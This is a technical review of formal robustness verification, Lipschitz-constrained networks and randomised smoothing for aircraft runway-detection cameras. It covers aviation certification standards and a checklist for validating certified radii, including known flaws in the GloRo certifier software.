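For 98% of the remaining 1,097 images, Marabou proved that no brightness shift of up to 0.1 (about 25 grey levels) changes the label. For shifts of up to 0.5, it proved the same for 87%. When noise could change each pixel independently by up to 0.05, Marabou proved 21% of the images robust, found counterexamples for 30% and apparently left the rest undecided. With noise of up to 0.1, it proved only 14 images robust. The average proof took 80 seconds for a brightness shift of 0.1, 315 seconds for noise of 0.05 and over half an hour for noise of 0.1.

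A solver can prove that a brightness shift is harmless without proving anything about perturbations in other directions. This matters because a brightness shift of 0.1 on a 32 × 32 greyscale image has an ℓ2 length of 3.2. The constrained CIFAR-10 classifiers, whose certificates cover every direction, certify radii of 0.14 to 0.42. No classifier could sensibly certify a radius of 3.2, since a perturbation of that length in the worst direction could erase many objects.

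### The position of a runway box

Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024) addressed localisation in *Verification for Object Detection*, using a method they later called VerifIoU. An existing bounding tool first calculates how far each edge of the predicted box can move under the perturbation. The method then finds the lowest IoU between the predicted box and the true runway box that those ranges allow.

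Applying interval arithmetic to the IoU formula gives a loose lower bound. Take the earlier 40 × 20 pixel box, which fits the runway exactly and whose edges can each move by 2 pixels. The overlap is at least 36 × 16 = 576 pixels, and the predicted box has an area of at most 44 × 24 = 1,056. Interval arithmetic combines these into an IoU of at least 576 / (800 + 1,056 − 576) = 0.45, which counts as a failure. But no single box has both the smallest overlap and the largest area. Cohen and colleagues noticed that IoU always rises as an edge moves towards its true position, so the worst box has each edge at one end of its allowed range, which leaves only 16 boxes to check. The true minimum is the 0.72 found earlier.

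Their runway network takes 256 × 256 colour images and outputs four coordinates for a single runway, with no default boxes, scores or non-maximum suppression. It has about 920,000 ReLUs, judging by its layer sizes, which is over a hundred times as many as the taxiing classifier. Verifying a network this large is feasible only because the method does not attempt exact answers. The team tested the network on 40 synthetic images of one airport, Reykjavík, seen from 0.6 to 2 kilometres away.

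CROWN combined with the exact IoU calculation guaranteed an IoU of at least 0.5 for 97% of the boxes when each pixel could change by up to 0.0004, a tenth of a grey level. At twice that noise, the share fell to 28%. For brightness shifts, it was 94% at 0.004 (one grey level) and 67% at two grey levels. Using plain IBP instead of CROWN in the first step gave no guarantees. Bounding the network took almost all the computing time. At a brightness shift of 0.002, the guarantee held close to the runway, but the guaranteed IoU fell to 0.34 far away.

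The team then combined their results with another group's verification of the network that finds the runway's key points in the crop. Their detector tolerated noise of 2 × 10⁻⁴ on every image tested, but the second network tolerated only 10⁻⁸, so the two together tolerate 10⁻⁸. That is smaller than the rounding error of ordinary 32-bit arithmetic on a bright pixel. Even this may be optimistic, because it assumes that the second network receives the same crop, and a perturbation that moves the box also moves the crop. At lower success rates, the failures can also add up. If 90% of images pass each stage, as few as 80% may pass both.

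### Full detectors at low resolution

*IoUCert* (Brückner, Mercado and colleagues, 2026) verified much more realistic detectors, including an SSD with 11.3 million weights and a YOLOv3-tiny with 8.7 million, both trained on LARD images resized to 128 × 128.

The procedure follows the condition suggested earlier for a single runway. It bounds every box's score and keeps each box whose highest possible score exceeds the best guaranteed score of any box, because the detector's output must be one of these. If all of them overlap the runway enough and carry the right label, the procedure has proved the image robust. If the bounds are too loose to decide, it splits neurons and tries again.

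SSD and YOLO output each box as a centre and a size, and converting these to edges too early discards information. Suppose the centre lies between 98 and 102 and the width between 36 and 44. The left edge is then between 76 and 84 and the right edge between 116 and 124. These ranges allow a box from 84 to 116, but it would be only 32 wide, which the detector cannot produce. For a true runway from 80 to 120, this impossible box gives an overlap of 0.8 in this dimension, while the worst box it can produce gives 0.9. Brückner and colleagues' new method keeps the centre and width limits as constraints on the edges, and they prove that the lowest IoU occurs at one of 169 candidate boxes. This also avoids the exponential in SSD's box sizes, since the limits on a width can be converted to pixels directly. The bounds were more than 50% tighter than those from Cohen and colleagues' method, but each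 took longer to compute, so total verification time was similar.

They tested each detector on 50 images that it handled correctly:

| Study | Network | Perturbation | Proved robust | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elboher and colleagues | Classifier, 32 × 32, about 8,000 ReLUs | Brightness, 0.1 | 98% | 80 s per proof |
| Elboher and colleagues | Same | Contrast, ±10% | 96% | 19 s per proof |
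| Elboher and colleagues | Same | Contrast, ±50% | 73% | 29 s per proof |
| Elboher and colleagues | Same | Noise, 0.05 | 21% | 315 s per proof |
| Cohen and colleagues | Box regression, 256 × 256, about 920,000 ReLUs | Noise, 0.0004 | 97% | – |
| Cohen and colleagues | Same | Brightness, 0.008 | 67% | – |
| Brückner and colleagues | SSD, 128 × 128 | Brightness, 0.01 | 48 of 50 | 29 s per image |
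| Brückner and colleagues | SSD, 128 × 128 | Brightness, 0.1 | 40 of 50 | 731 s per image |
| Brückner and colleagues | YOLOv3-tiny, 128 × 128 | Brightness, 0.1 | 50 of 50 | 191 s per image |
| Brückner and colleagues | YOLOv3-tiny, 128 × 128 | Brightness, 0.5 | 40 of 50 | 593 s per image |

For the SSD, the program reached a definite answer on every image up to a brightness change of 0.3, so the ten images it did not prove at 0.1 are real failures. With a Lipschitz certificate, an unproven image could be either a real failure or the result of a loose bound.

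Each of these perturbations is controlled by a single number, whereas independent noise on a 128-pixel colour image is controlled by 49,152, and the two earlier studies suggest that the results would be far worse. The detectors are also simplified. Brückner and colleagues replaced max pooling with average pooling to reduce the number of cases, and they assume one runway per image, which excludes the multi-runway airports in LARD 2.0. Resolution also matters for landing, because a runway that fills 7 × 16 pixels of a 1024-pixel image fills about 1 × 2 pixels of a 128-pixel one.

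Two other papers formulate the problem more generally. *Formal Verification of Object Detection* (Raviv, Elboher and colleagues, 2024) extends the verification problem from classifiers to object detectors. *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) includes non-maximum suppression in a probabilistic proof that objects do not disappear. Brückner and colleagues, whose work competes with both, object that the first method works only on toy networks and that the second can issue invalid certificates even for small networks.

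### Networks trained for easy verification

Plain IBP proved nothing about Cohen and colleagues' network because the network was not trained for it. Interval-bound training includes the intervals in the loss. For each training image, it computes the worst scores the intervals allow and penalises the network if the true class does not have the highest score in that worst case. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) expresses the quantity needed for this training as a lower bound on the gap between the scores of the true class and each rival. Training pushes the weights towards values that keep the intervals narrow, and verification afterwards takes little more computation than running the network twice.

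Interval training is the method most similar to a Lipschitz constraint, since both restrict the network to get a bound that takes little compute. Interval training tightens the bound around the training images for a chosen ℓ∞ budget, while a Lipschitz constraint limits the network's slope everywhere. Ducoffe tried a related form of certified training on a network that predicts stresses in an aircraft structure from the loads on it. On the five outputs hardest to stabilise, it reduced the success rate of attacks by 5 to 10% compared with the earlier models.

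Nirala and Sarkar applied interval bounds to a YOLO runway detector in a 2025 conference paper. According to Brückner and colleagues, the detector can be verified without splitting the problem into cases, but the test networks were toy models without the multi-scale heads of a real detector. Cohen and colleagues also propose certified training as a next step, because their IoU calculation adds so little time that a training loop could include it.

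### Randomised smoothing

Smoothing avoids the inside of the network altogether. For a classifier, it adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the image and returns the label that wins most often. If the winning label appears with probability p, the certified ℓ2 radius is

r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability to the matching number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, r is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. The formula has the same form as score divided by slope. Φ⁻¹(p), seen as a function of the image, has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ whatever network lies underneath, so the noise creates a known slope where the weights do not provide one.

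Smoothing needs so many runs because the true p is unknown. If 100 noisy copies all get the same label, we can be 99.9% sure only that p exceeds 0.933, which gives a radius of 1.5σ. If 2,000 copies all get the same label, the lower bound on p rises to 0.9965 and the radius to 2.7σ.

The 2020 median-smoothing work applies the idea to boxes by taking the median of each coordinate over the noisy copies. If the perturbation's length equals σ, the median stays between the original 16th and 84th percentiles. With the 2,000 runs used in that work, those are roughly the 317th and 1,683rd values in sorted order, plus a small allowance for chance. The detector must still find the runway under the noise. At σ = 0.25, the noise on each colour value is about 64 grey levels, two and a half times the contrast of the faint distant runway used as an example throughout. A smaller σ makes detection easier but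 weakens the certificate.

### The three approaches side by side

| | Verification after training | Lipschitz-constrained network | Randomised smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbations covered | ℓ∞ noise, brightness, contrast, motion blur | ℓ2 | ℓ2 |
| When the work is done | After training, on chosen images | During training | At inference, on every image |
| Computation per image | From under a second to about 40 minutes on average in the studies above | One run of the network | Hundreds or thousands of runs; 2,000 for detection |
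| Exactness | Exact if a complete solver finishes; otherwise a lower limit | Lower limit | Lower limit, with a small chance of being wrong |
| Outputs covered so far | Labels and the box of a single object | Labels, pixel maps and prediction sets | Labels, pixel maps and boxes |
| Effect on accuracy | None on the weights, but the network must be small or simplified | Lower, especially with many classes | Lower as the noise increases |
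| Use in flight | No | Yes | Too slow at a camera's frame rate |

The best argument for a solver is that it can check a requirement as an engineer would state it. A requirement for a landing camera might read "if the brightness changes by up to a tenth, the box still overlaps the runway by at least half". IoUCert proves or refutes this, and a refutation gives the developer an image that violates the requirement. No ℓ2 radius can express the requirement, because a brightness shift of 0.1 on a 128-pixel colour image has length 22. A designer of a constrained network could handle this case by first subtracting each image's average brightness, which cannot lengthen a perturbation. But every other operating condition would need its own method, and this one would fail on an overexposed image.

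A solver's proof covers only the images it was run on, and the camera will see none of them during a landing. Proofs for all fifty images in a sample are some evidence about similar images, but if the true failure rate were nearly 6%, all fifty would still be proved one time in twenty. A constrained classifier computes a margin along with its prediction for each camera frame, even at an airport nobody tested. That margin will usually be small, and there is not yet an equivalent for the bounding box.

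The accuracy advantage of an unconstrained network is still partly theoretical. A solver can in principle verify the most accurate detector available, but in these studies the researchers shrank the images or simplified the network until the proofs finished. LipSSD runs at 1024 pixels with almost no loss of clean accuracy on runways, but without a proof. A manufacturer could reasonably use a solver during design, on low-resolution crops and specified operating conditions, and keep the Lipschitz margin as a check in flight.

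### Whether constrained networks are easier to verify

No published study appears to compare the same solver's running times on constrained and unconstrained networks. Ducoffe lists weight constraints, data augmentation and certified training as three ways to make a network more stable, but her reported results cover only the last two. The closest measurement is the conformal-prediction audit by Massena's group, in which the Lipschitz bounds were less pessimistic than CROWN's on a smaller network. That audit compares two bounds on two networks and does not test a solver.

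In theory, GroupSort and the Lipschitz constraint should both make verification by a solver somewhat easier. Sorting a pair (a, b) needs only one ReLU, because the larger value is b + ReLU(a − b) and the smaller is a − ReLU(a − b). A GroupSort layer therefore has half as many switches as a ReLU layer of the same width. If the network up to that layer is 1-Lipschitz, an ℓ2 perturbation of length ε can change the gap a − b by at most √2·ε. Pairs whose values differ by more than that in one run on the unperturbed input cannot swap, so the solver can fix their switches before it starts.

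Neither advantage carries over fully to the perturbations that the aviation studies use. Brightness shifts have a large ℓ2 norm, so few pairs would be fixed in advance. For pixel noise, an orthogonal layer can make interval bounds much looser. A row of 576 weights, each 1/24, has length 1 and satisfies the ℓ2 constraint, but the absolute weights add up to 24, so IBP widens the interval 24-fold in one layer.

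A Lipschitz certificate could still save time as a filter. Ducoffe's verification pipeline for the stress-prediction network runs an attack first, then CROWN, and sends only the undecided cases to an exact solver. The attack found all the unstable points, about 45% of the 1,000 tested, and few points reached the solver. A Lipschitz margin could be checked before running CROWN, since it requires no computation beyond the prediction, and it would remove the cases where a converted ℓ2 radius is already large enough. CALM's planned work with Decomon should show how many such cases there are.

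## What the bound adds to certification evidence, and how it must be checked

A manufacturer that wants to use a neural network on an aircraft has to convince an aviation authority, in Europe the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), that the aircraft is safe. The industry standards that manufacturers follow assume that a programmer chose every instruction in the software, so a Lipschitz bound does not fit neatly into them.

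### What certification asks for

*DEEL AI Certification workgroup* (Pagetti, 2022) defines certification as evaluating an argument that a system complies with the regulations. Manufacturers usually make this argument by following mature standards, which authorities accept as a means of compliance.

Certification starts with engineers listing the aircraft's functions, asking what would happen if each one failed, and grading the result from "no safety effect" to "catastrophic". The grade helps determine whether the function needs a backup and how strict its development must be, from level E up to level A. A landing camera that misses a runway while the pilot is looking at it is a nuisance, but one that feeds a wrong position to the autopilot without anyone noticing could be catastrophic.

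The engineers then write requirements for the system, divide them among its software and hardware, and verify each one. The software standard is DO-178C, known in Europe as ED-12C. Developers must connect the software's behaviour to documented requirements and show by testing that it meets each of them, as Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains.

A trained network breaks this chain from requirement to code. If a requirement limits the error in the runway's position, a programmer can point to the lines of conventional code that calculate the position, but nobody can pick out the weights that calculate it in a network, because training sets millions of them together.

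The usual measures of software testing also mean little for neural networks. Testers of ordinary software check that their tests execute every instruction and branch. In a neural network, nearly every image runs the same instructions, so a few images can give complete coverage and reveal almost nothing about the network's behaviour. Testers also sort inputs into equivalence classes, groups that the software should treat alike, and test a few members of each. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, in a white paper discussed below, consider such classes extremely difficult to define when the inputs are pixels.

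Robustness also has a broader meaning in aviation than in machine learning. DO-178C uses the word for software that keeps operating correctly despite abnormal inputs and conditions. Developers specify what the software should do in such cases, review the code for that behavior, and test it with invalid values and failed sensors. For a camera, abnormal inputs would include a frozen picture or a half-covered lens, neither of which is a small perturbation of a good image.

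### The DEEL white paper

DEEL's certification group began work in April 2019. It brought together certification specialists and AI researchers from aviation, rail and the car industry, including members from Airbus, Thales, Safran, Renault and SNCF. Its main result was the white paper *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021). An EASA expert was among the reviewers, but the paper has no regulatory force.

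The group chose robustness as one of the properties that would make a learned system easier to certify. It defines global robustness as the ability to perform the intended function with abnormal or unknown inputs, which is close to the meaning of robustness in DO-178C. It defines local robustness as "the extent to which the system provides equivalent responses for similar inputs". A Lipschitz certificate is evidence of local robustness only.

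In the white paper, Delseny and colleagues list Lipschitz networks among the methods that could provide local robustness by construction. They write that such guarantees might at least "define classes of equivalence around a given example". One test would then stand for every image within the certified radius, as one test stands for a whole equivalence class in ordinary software.

On a landing approach, these classes would be tiny. In a LARD image, a heading change of a tenth of a degree moves the whole scene sideways by about 1.5 pixels, and shifting even a distant runway by one pixel changes the image by about 1 in ℓ2 norm. If a test image has a certified radius of 0.3, the next camera frame probably lies outside its class.

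Delseny and colleagues also distinguish proving a property with a solver after training from "a priori" provability, which means building the property into the design. The a priori approach requires one argument that the design constraint implies the property and another that the finished network satisfies the constraint. For a 1-Lipschitz classifier, the first is the short proof that the radius is M/(L√2), where M is the margin. The second concerns the numbers stored on a particular computer and is much easier to get wrong.

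They write that smoothness may not be necessary for the function but will be "very useful to certification". A landing system's requirements would cover runways and position errors, not Lipschitz constants, so the bound would be a derived requirement under DO-178C, meaning one that developers add themselves and that does not trace back to the requirements they received.

### Rules still in preparation

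ED-324, also numbered ARP6983, is the standard meant to fill the gap. A joint committee of EUROCAE, the European body for aviation equipment standards, and its American counterpart SAE International has worked on it since 2019. The committee, SAE G-34/EUROCAE WG-114 (2025), aimed to publish it in June 2026 under the title "Development and Assurance guidelines for Aeronautical Systems and Equipment Implemented with Machine Learning".

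According to ANITI's 2023 slides, ED-324 will sit between the existing system-level standard and the software and hardware standards. It will cover the conditions in which the function must work, data management, model design, model verification, and verification of the implemented model. A Lipschitz constraint could contribute to the last three. Engineers would choose the constraint during model design, calculate certified radii during model verification, and recheck the Lipschitz constant on the implemented model.

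EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on the draft from August to mid-September 2025 and called it a "process standard". Under such a standard, developers mainly show that they followed a disciplined series of steps. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published in June, still listed ED-324 as under development. EUROCAE's page for the working group gives June 2027 as the target for a supporting document. EUROCAE also plans a separate report on information security by the end of 2026, so deliberate attacks on a camera may end up partly under security rules, which the DEEL white paper left out.

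EASA's own rules are also unfinished. According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), the agency published a first proposal in November 2025, closed the comment period in March 2026 and issued a new concept paper in June. As of September, it had yet to publish its responses to the comments or a planned second proposal. EASA had earlier managed MLEAP, a two-year research project to find concrete means of compliance for "learning assurance", its term for evidence about how developers trained and tested a model. Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried out the project.

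The American position is similar. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems (2026)*, the final report of a research project that ran from 2021 to 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence. In 2016, the US Federal Aviation Administration began drafting a list of "overarching properties" that would be enough to certify any product. By 2019 there were three: the defined functions are the right ones, the implementation is correct under foreseeable conditions, and anything extra in it does no unacceptable harm.

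A Lipschitz bound fits a list of properties better than it fits a process standard, because the bound depends on the finished weights, not on how they were produced. It would still support only part of the second property, since a stable network can give wrong outputs.

### "Meet certification requirement"

Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues ended their February 2022 presentation of the DEEL method, *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, with a list of advantages that includes "Meet certification requirement". They do not name a requirement, a standard or an authority in the slides.

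The claim cannot be literally true. A month later, Pagetti said in a talk that existing certification standards did not address machine-learning products, notably the learning phase, and that theoretical results on machine learning were not mature. She presented robustness as one of seven main challenges, and her slides on DEEL's certification work do not mention Lipschitz networks.

The line is defensible if read more narrowly. The white paper's certification specialists had asked for properties that developers can prove by design, and a 1-Lipschitz classifier has one. Mamalet contributed to both documents, so he may have had that request in mind. However, the request is not a requirement set by an authority.

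In their white paper, Delseny and colleagues call provable guarantees "more desirable" than empirical tests, though harder to obtain. They want research to put properties before performance, and they complain that there are few guidelines for building networks with useful properties. They mention Lipschitz constraints alongside monotonic networks, whose output never falls when a chosen input rises, and solvers that work on trained networks, but do not say that they prefer Lipschitz constraints.

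### What the bound offers a certification engineer

The Lipschitz constant holds for every input, including inputs altered in ways nobody thought to test. Delseny and colleagues call unknown perturbations the trickier part of robustness, because developers cannot write test cases for them. A certified radius covers any that are small enough to fall within it.

Developers also fix the constant before seeing any results, and it does not depend on how hard anyone has tried to attack the network. The white paper notes that attackers had broken each published defence within weeks.

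An authority could check the bound without trusting the developer. It would need the weights and the list of layers, but not the training data or the training code. This check is most useful when the developer retrains the network. Solver proofs for particular images don't apply to the new weights, so the developer would have to repeat them all, whereas calculating the new layers' norms is quick.

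Calculating the margin in flight takes almost no extra computation, so a system could treat a small margin as a reason to distrust the prediction.

There is also some evidence that the constraint speeds up formal proofs. ANITI's slides compare proof times for constrained and unconstrained networks on ACAS Xu, a much smaller problem than image processing. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system that uses large tables to choose among five pieces of advice, such as "strong left" or "clear of conflict". Neural networks can replace the tables and cut the memory from 4 gigabytes to 3 megabytes. The researchers divided the possible inputs into small boxes and tried to prove, for each box, that the networks never give advice that the table would not give there.

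| Networks | Time, 304,000 boxes | Proved | Time, about 36 million boxes | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original networks from an earlier verification study | 5 days | 84% | More than a year | – |
| Adversarially trained | 17 hours | 94% | 29 days | 93.4% |
| Labelled "deellip" | 26 minutes | 92% | 3 days | 92.9% |

On the smaller set, the networks labelled "deellip", after DEEL's library, took about a fortieth of the time the adversarially trained ones did, with nearly the same success rate. On the larger set they took about a tenth. The slides don't give these networks' sizes or training settings, so the constraint may not explain the whole speedup. ACAS Xu also takes only a handful of numbers as input, so the result may not carry over to cameras.

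The same project shows that an incomplete proof can still be useful. The team designed a hybrid system with a backup for cases where the networks do not reproduce the table. If 92% of the boxes have a proof, the backup has to handle the other 8%. A landing camera has no table of correct answers, so its backup would have to be another sensor or the pilot.

### Fog, glare and dirt

The most serious objection is that an ℓ2 ball does not describe what happens to a camera. Delseny and colleagues write that, for images in particular, "similarity between two inputs cannot be reduced to a distance in Lq", the family of norms that includes ℓ2. Rough calculations for a 1024 × 1024 colour image show the scale of the mismatch:

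| Disturbance | ℓ2 length |
|---|---|
| One speck of dust darkens 20 × 20 pixels by 0.3 | About 10 |
| Thin haze moves every colour value 5% of the way to white, from an average of 0.5 | At least 44 |
| Glare brightens 100 × 100 pixels by 0.5 | About 87 |

The image classifiers with the best certified results have certified radii well below 1 on many images. The Lipschitz bound still applies to glare, but it only guarantees that the scores change by at most 87, which is useless when the scores differ by 0.42.

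Larger certified radii would not solve the problem of fog and dirt. A perturbation of length 1.8 can erase a distant runway, so no correct classifier could tolerate every perturbation as large as the one a speck of dust causes. Engineers therefore have to test fog and dirt directly, with recorded or simulated images, or model them as image changes controlled by a few numbers, which a solver can check. The certificate can only add assurance about small changes that those tests don't include.

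The bound adds modestly to certification evidence. An ordinary network can change its answer after an invisible change to the image, which makes any test result doubtful, since a slightly different image might have failed. A certificate removes that doubt for the tested image. It does not support generalizing from the tested images to the rest of the approach, which is the step for which developers need the most evidence.

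### The margin as a warning signal

A certificate also does not show that a prediction is correct, so a monitor based on the margin could accept wrong predictions with large margins. It could also accept images unlike anything in the training data. For example, suppose the one-dimensional classifier f(x) = x − 1.5 is trained on points between 0 and 3. At x = 100, its score and certified radius are both 98.5, even though 100 is far outside the training range. Serrurier and colleagues listed outlier detection as future work in their 2022 slides.

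ANITI's certification researchers argue that such a monitor should reject the images on which the network is wrong, which are not always the unfamiliar ones. Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would discard valid predictions. They also consider the choice of rejection threshold crucial, and note that many studies avoid choosing one by averaging over all thresholds.

The published results for the largest LipNeXt networks suggest that a monitor rejecting every prediction with a certified radius below 36/255 would discard about 12% of the correct ones on CIFAR-10 and about 28% on ImageNet. Whether a landing system could tolerate this depends on how the rejections are spread over time. Losing a few scattered frames would hardly matter, but a distant runway will tend to produce small margins, and therefore rejections, for many seconds in a row.

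A designer would also need to know how many errors the monitor catches, and no one seems to have measured this on runway images. Detectors have no certificate for their boxes, so the most likely first use of a constrained network is as a classifier that checks whether the crop contains a runway.

### When the software overstates the radius

A certified radius is too large whenever the software's value for L is too small. This error is easy to make because the network still runs normally, its accuracy does not change, and its reported robustness improves.

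Power iteration, the usual way to estimate a layer's spectral norm, is prone to this error. It measures how much the layer stretches one vector, so its estimate approaches the norm from below. Suppose a layer has singular values of 1 and 0.9, and the random starting vector has only 1% of its squared length along the direction that stretches most. The first estimate is 0.901, rising to 0.942 after ten steps and 0.998 after twenty. If the software stopped at 0.942 and divided the weights by it, the layer's actual Lipschitz constant would be 1.06.

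Small errors of this kind compound. If each of 30 layers has a constant of 1.01 instead of 1, the bound for the whole network is 1.35. A prediction with a reported radius of 0.30 then has a guaranteed radius of only 0.22.

Gram iteration, which Delattre and colleagues introduced in 2023, approaches the norm from above. It starts from the Frobenius norm, which is at least as large as the spectral norm because it also counts the smaller singular values. It then replaces the matrix M with MᵀM, which squares every singular value, and repeats. Squaring makes the largest singular value dominate, so the Frobenius norm gets closer and closer to the spectral norm. After n rounds, taking the 2ⁿ-th root undoes the squaring. For the layer with singular values 1 and 0.9, the estimates are:

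| Rounds | Gram iteration |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.345 |
| 1 | 1.134 |
| 2 | 1.046 |
| 3 | 1.011 |
| 4 | 1.001 |

Stopping early makes the certified radius too small, which is the safe direction for an error.

Power iteration's error affects layers that use Björck iteration less than layers that use spectral normalisation alone, because the Björck update pulls singular values slightly above 1 back below it. If a poor norm estimate leaves a singular value at 1.06, one step reduces it to 0.995. Stopping Björck iteration early does not invalidate the certificate, but the scores then respond less to the input than the bound allows, so the margins and certified radii are smaller than they could be.

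### Reduced precision and quantisation

Aircraft computers have limited memory, so developers often store weights with fewer digits than they used in training. Delseny and colleagues recommend verifying that Lipschitz bounds in particular still hold on the final platform after a change such as from 64-bit to 16-bit numbers.

Rounding to 16-bit floating point changes each weight by at most about one part in 2,048. For an orthogonal layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, this could raise the spectral norm by at most 1.1%, which compounds to a factor of 1.39 over 30 such layers. The real increase is usually much smaller because rounding errors mostly cancel.

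Storing weights as 8-bit integers (quantisation) is coarser. If the largest weight in the same layer is 0.2, each weight can be off by up to 0.0008, and random errors of that size can raise the norm by about 2%. Over 30 layers, the allowance compounds to a factor of 1.8.

Rounding inside the calculation is a different problem. Rounding is a staircase function, and a staircase has no finite Lipschitz constant, because an arbitrarily small step can cross an edge. The solution is to treat the error as a fixed allowance. Suppose the scores that the aircraft's computer produces are never further than E, in ℓ2 length, from the scores that exact arithmetic would give with the same weights. This error can shrink the margin by up to √2·E at the original image and by the same amount at the perturbed one, so the certified radius becomes

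r = (M − 2√2·E) / (L√2)

With M = 0.42, L = 1 and E = 0.05, the radius falls from 0.30 to 0.20. A prediction with a margin below 0.14 gets no certificate.

For 32-bit arithmetic, E should be negligible. ANITI researchers built ACETONE, a tool that converts a trained network into simple C code whose worst-case running time engineers can calculate, as certification also requires. The code's outputs matched those of the training software to about one part in a million. This figure comes from test inputs, so it is not a proven limit, but it is tens of thousands of times smaller than the margins.

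### A flawed certifier and a verified one

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, examined the published software for GloRo, the training method that adds an artificial class to signal that a prediction is not certifiably robust. GloRo's mathematics is sound, but they found three ways to make the software certify predictions that were not robust.

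The worst flaw was in the software's power iteration. After each multiplication, the software divides the vector by its length to keep the numbers in range, and it adds 10⁻⁹ to the length to avoid dividing by zero. When a layer's weights are tiny, 10⁻⁹ is larger than the length. For a layer with a single weight of 10⁻⁵, the vector should return to length 1 after each step but shrinks to about 0.09, and the software underestimated the layer's Lipschitz constant by almost 6%.

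To exploit this, the researchers trained an ordinary network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, to 98.45% accuracy without trying to make it robust. They then repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last. These changes cancel, so the network's predictions and true Lipschitz constant stayed essentially the same, but the software's estimate of the constant fell sharply. The software then certified 98.42% of the 10,000 test images as both correctly classified and robust at ε = 1.58, a distance equivalent to changing every pixel by about 14 grey levels. The researchers found adversarial examples within that distance for 8,682 of the certified images.

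The second flaw was that, when calculating the score of the artificial class, the software excluded every class whose score equalled the winner's, instead of only the winner. If all the scores were equal, no classes remained, and the software certified the prediction for any ε. An image that produces such a tie lies on the boundary between classes, so its true radius is zero. An attacker with access to the weights can search for one by gradient descent. The third flaw was a rounding error that made the software calculate a Lipschitz constant of 0 for a network with weights near 10⁻³⁸ and certify everything.

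These flaws appeared only when someone chose unusual weights or inputs, and the software's results on normally trained networks were almost right. They still matter in aviation because an authority has to be able to rely on the tool even when it doesn't know how the supplier produced the weights. The same type of mistake has also occurred outside this program, in the published activation with a constant of √2 and in the first SLL layers.

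Tobler and colleagues then wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language whose compiler checks a mathematical proof that the code meets its specification. The program calculates upper bounds on the Lipschitz constants once, using Gram iteration. It then checks each prediction against them in about 8 milliseconds, whatever the size of the network.

The program computes a separate constant for each pair of classes i and j by multiplying the norms of all the layers before the last by the length of the difference between the last layer's rows for i and j. The prediction is robust if the top class's score exceeds every other class's score by more than ε times the constant for that pair. This test is at least as tight as the general √2 formula because it accounts for how the two scores change together.

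The program avoids floating-point errors by calculating with exact fractions. To stop the fractions from growing without limit, it truncates them to 16 decimal places and adds the largest possible truncation error to the bound. It calculates square roots by a method whose result is always above the true value.

| Dataset | ε | Accuracy (%) | Correct and certified (%) | Shortfall against GloRo's software (points) | Time to compute the constants |
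|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.4 | 95.40 | 0.01 | 17 minutes |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 0.25 | 89.1 | 79.54 | 0.03 | 20 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 57.7 | 35.95 | 0.22 | 19 hours |

On MNIST, the share of images that survived the attacks was only 1.72 points above the certified share. Requiring a proof therefore lowered the robustness figure by at most 1.72 points, and stronger attacks could have lowered the surviving share by no more than that.

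The approach is far from covering a runway network. The program handles only fully connected layers with ReLU activations and no bias terms, so it excludes convolutions and GroupSort. This restriction explains the weak accuracy on CIFAR-10, where LipNeXt certifies more than twice as many images at the same radius. The calculation took 19 hours for CIFAR-10, and a LARD image has 1,024 times as many colour values as a CIFAR-10 image. A usable version would have to work with convolution kernels directly, which Tobler and colleagues think may be possible.

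The proof also has gaps. It assumes a few textbook facts about vectors and matrices, which is reasonable. More seriously, it assumes the network runs in exact arithmetic, while the real one uses floating point, so the allowance E must still be obtained separately.

### Checks on the deployed weights

These failures suggest a set of checks that a developer or an authority could run before relying on a certified radius:

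1. **Use the weights that will fly.** The layers that guarantee the constraint exist only during training, and later steps may round or quantise the exported network, so the checks have to start from the final file.
2. **Bound every linear layer from above.** Gram iteration or a similar method should run in higher precision than the deployed network uses. For convolutions, the calculation has to match the padding and stride, and it has to cover the whole layer, not just the reshaped kernel.
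3. **Account for everything between the linear layers.** Overlapping max pooling, skip connections, concatenated branches and the √(fan-out/fan-in) rescaling can all raise the constant.
4. **Include the image processing.** Many vision systems divide the pixel values by a standard deviation of about 0.23 before the network sees them, which multiplies the constant by more than 4. Enlarging a crop by copying each pixel into a 2 × 2 block doubles it.
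5. **Calculate the radius with the measured constant.** If the product of all these factors is 1.08, then L is 1.08. Assuming L = 1 because the design intended it would repeat the mistake that the check is supposed to catch.
6. **Subtract an allowance for rounding.** Engineers need a limit on E for the actual processor, and comparing its outputs with a high-precision version on test images gives only a first estimate.
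7. **Attack the network inside its certified radii.** A single success disproves the certificate. Failure to find one proves little, but this test would have exposed the false MNIST result at once.
8. **Try awkward cases on the certifier itself.** Tied scores, an all-zero output, very small weights, and layers rescaled so that their effects cancel all defeated a published tool.

The developer would have to repeat the first seven checks each time they retrain the network or change its number format or processor, and the last check each time someone modifies the certifier.
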